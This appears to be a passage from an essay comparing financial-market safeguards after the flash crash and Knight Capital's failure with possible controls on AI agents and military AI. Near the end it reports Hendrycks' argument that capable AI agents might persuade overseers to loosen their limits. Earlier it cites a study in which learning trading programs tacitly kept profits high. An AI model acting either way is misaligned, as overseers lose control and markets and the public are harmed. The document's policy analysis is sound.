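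War includes both kinds of decision. Warships have had automated defences since at least the 1980s because incoming missiles, like trades in a speed race, can come too fast for a person to respond. The decision to escalate a conflict usually allows more time. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had only minutes, but that was enough time to call the radar stations and reason that a real attack would involve far more missiles. He correctly reported a malfunction.

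Scharre doesn't think that military competition makes full automation inevitable. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he argues that there is no AI arms race, but warns that competition could still lead people to lose control and that the mere belief in a race could lead militaries to skimp on testing. Rodriguez, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, notes in a summary that AI takes up only about 1% of the US defence budget.

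Competition therefore forces people to hand decisions over to automated systems when a late decision is worthless. Otherwise, it does so only when human review costs the business more than it saves, which depends partly on who pays for mistakes.

### Do rules come only after a disaster?

The dates of the main US measures show that regulators acted after a disaster in some cases but not in all. Accounts of the flash crash can give the impression that they act only after one. Defense One (2015), for example, describes how the SEC updated the market's circuit breakers after the crash.

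| Measure | Date | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Market access rule | Proposed January 2010, adopted November 2010 | Proposed before the flash crash, adopted 21 months before Knight's failure |
| Pauses in single stocks | June 2010 | A month after the flash crash |
| New York Stock Exchange's first kill switch filing | December 2013 | 16 months after Knight's failure |
| Regulation SCI, on exchanges' systems | Adopted November 2014 | After the failures at BATS, Nasdaq and Knight |
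| Regulation AT, on futures trading | Proposed November 2015, withdrawn June 2020 | More than five years after the flash crash |

The market access rule shows that regulation can come before a disaster. The SEC had seen smaller accidents and could work out what a larger one might cost. The flash crash may have made the rule easier to adopt, but the final version differed little from the pre-crash draft. The futures industry's trade association had also published voluntary recommendations on market access before the crash.

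The dates better support a more modest claim, that disasters make regulators act faster. Trading pauses for single stocks began about a month after the flash crash. The market access rule took ten months from proposal to adoption and another year to take full effect. The CFTC proposed Regulation AT years after the crash and eventually abandoned it. That is only weak evidence that regulators need a recent disaster to overcome opposition, because its plan to collect firms' source code would have been unpopular at any time.

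The market access rule also shows that regulating early may not be enough. The rule was already in force when Knight's router failed, but Knight had no automatic block on its total exposure. The SEC brought its first enforcement case under the rule only after that failure.

### Would the same controls work for AI agents?

Pre-trade controls work well on a stock exchange partly because of how the market is organized. The table compares exchange trading with general AI agents, which might write code, send e-mails, book travel and pay bills.

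| Condition | US stock trading | General AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Every action passes through one gate | Yes, for orders sent to exchanges | No |
| Numbers can measure the harm | Mostly | For spending, but not for a leaked secret |
| A licensed firm guards the gate | Yes, a broker-dealer | Only in some regulated fields |
| The firm at fault bears most of the loss | Often | Often not, unless the law requires it |
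| Someone can reverse the action or pay compensation | Usually | Sometimes |

Exchanges accept orders only from their members, so a trading program can't reach an exchange without passing through a member's market access controls. Even in trading, this checkpoint is incomplete, since about half of US share volume trades off exchanges. A general AI agent has many more ways to act. If a company stops it from emailing a confidential file, it may still be able to upload the file to a website.

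The nearest equivalent to a pre-trade control is a check on each tool an agent uses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) calls this "action control" and applies it when the agent acts. A company can do this for the tools it provides, as Robinhood does with its list of trading commands. The check is less useful when a tool lets the agent write and run its own programs, because a single permission then covers many different actions. Such checks are also optional for most businesses. If they slow agents down, companies that skip them will have an advantage, as brokers that sold naked access did.

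The *Overview* proposes that AI providers control access to dangerous capabilities by offering them only through cloud services and checking who their customers are. This would not work for a model that anyone can download and run.

Simple limits suit harms that can be measured. A broker's computer can reject an order by comparing a price or a total with a limit, and caps on an AI agent's spending, messages or file deletions work the same way. But no simple limit can tell good medical advice from bad, or tell whether a trading agent is acting on a false report.

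Groups of agents can also cause harm that no single action reveals. In their 2026 paper on AI governance in finance, Aldridge and Krawciw summarize a 2025 study in which trading programs that learned from experience kept their profits above the competitive level without agreeing or communicating. Their orders need not have looked like errors, so limits on price and size would not have helped. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) write more generally that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. They add that modern agents often communicate in free-form language, whereas exchanges require orders in a fixed format that a computer can easily check.

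A broker-dealer controls access to the market under a licence, and it can be fined or lose the right to trade if it neglects its checks. Most businesses that use AI agents have no such licence. Hammond and colleagues suggest giving each agent a unique identifier so that it can build up a reputation. Exchanges similarly attach a code to a broker's orders, but that code works because a regulated firm is legally responsible for everything sent under it.

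Knight paid for its own mistake, which gave every other broker a reason to check its router. But when an AI agent gives bad advice or leaks personal data, much of the harm falls on people outside the company. The *Overview* recommends making AI companies legally liable for what their systems do, for example through strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it has been careful. However, a company can't pay more than it has, and Knight survived its loss only because investors rescued it. It can also be hard to decide who should pay when several systems cause harm together, as the long dispute over the flash crash shows.

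**Reversal and compensation.** Exchanges can cancel mistaken trades. They cancelled very few of Knight's, but money could repair the harm done by the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend designing AI systems so that people can undo their actions. A company can often make this possible by keeping backups or holding an agent's payments for a day, but some harms, such as a death or a leaked secret, can't be undone.

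The controls should therefore transfer well to some uses and badly to others. An agent that buys office supplies meets most of the conditions. Its payments go through a licensed bank, a spending cap limits the damage, the company loses its own money if the agent makes a mistake, and the company can return many of the goods. An agent that answers medical questions meets few of the conditions, so it will need different safeguards, such as testing its answers before release.

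### Can a war have a trading halt?

Sources disagree about whether circuit breakers, which might seem easier to copy because they do not need to judge each action, are a useful model for military AI. Scharre doubts that they would work in war. He wrote in Foreign Policy (2018) that regulators had used them to manage the risk of flash crashes but that battlefields have nothing similar. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law recommends single-stock circuit breakers as a model for military AI.

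Market safeguards would carry over only partly to warfare. A military can program its systems to stop when activity exceeds a limit, which would serve the same purpose as a trading firm's kill switch. But an exchange's pause stops every trader at once, so nobody loses by waiting, while an army that stops alone may give its enemy a chance to attack. Two armies would need to agree to stop together, and each would have to trust that the other's systems had stopped, because warring states have no authority above them to enforce a pause as an exchange does.

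Even in a market, stopping alone can cause trouble. During the flash crash, many firms switched off their own programs, and losing so many buyers helped push some shares down to a cent. Defense One proposes keeping a person in the decision as a "human circuit breaker", citing Petrov. That works only if the person has time to think, as Petrov did.

### An optimistic and a pessimistic reading

On an optimistic reading, the trading industry accepted limits on automation and kept its benefits. Trading stayed cheap and fast, pre-trade checks became much faster, and no US broker since Knight has lost as much to a runaway program. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar outcome for AI in general, with people keeping control through automatic limits and monitoring instead of approving every action.

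The best reply is that trading was an unusually easy case. The market access rule applied to every competing broker, exchanges could refuse orders from anyone else, and the programs had narrow tasks. A malfunctioning order router doesn't look for a way around its limits, but Hendrycks argues that capable AI agents might persuade their overseers to loosen them, and that competition will favour agents with weaker constraints. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens adds that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, AI won't necessarily keep behaving like earlier technologies. Even in trading, inspectors still find brokers with badly set limits.

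On a pessimistic reading, regulators contained the worst accidents but did not address the race for speed. Firms went from saving milliseconds to saving nanoseconds, and proposals that would have removed most of the reward for speed made little progress. Nobody brought back human approval of each trade. If AI companies compete the same way, regulators may again limit the damage without changing the incentives that cause it.

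A defender of the rules can answer that they were meant to prevent accidents, not to end the race. Society can accept a wasteful race if the accidents it causes are small enough. In London, sniping cost investors only a tiny fraction of the value of each trade, which is tolerable in a market that otherwise works well.

The optimistic reading fits trading better, because the remaining accidents have cost money and the market has recovered from them. That reading would offer little reassurance in a field where one accident could kill many people. The *Overview* contrasts the flash crash, from which the market soon recovered, with a flash war, which could do catastrophic harm.
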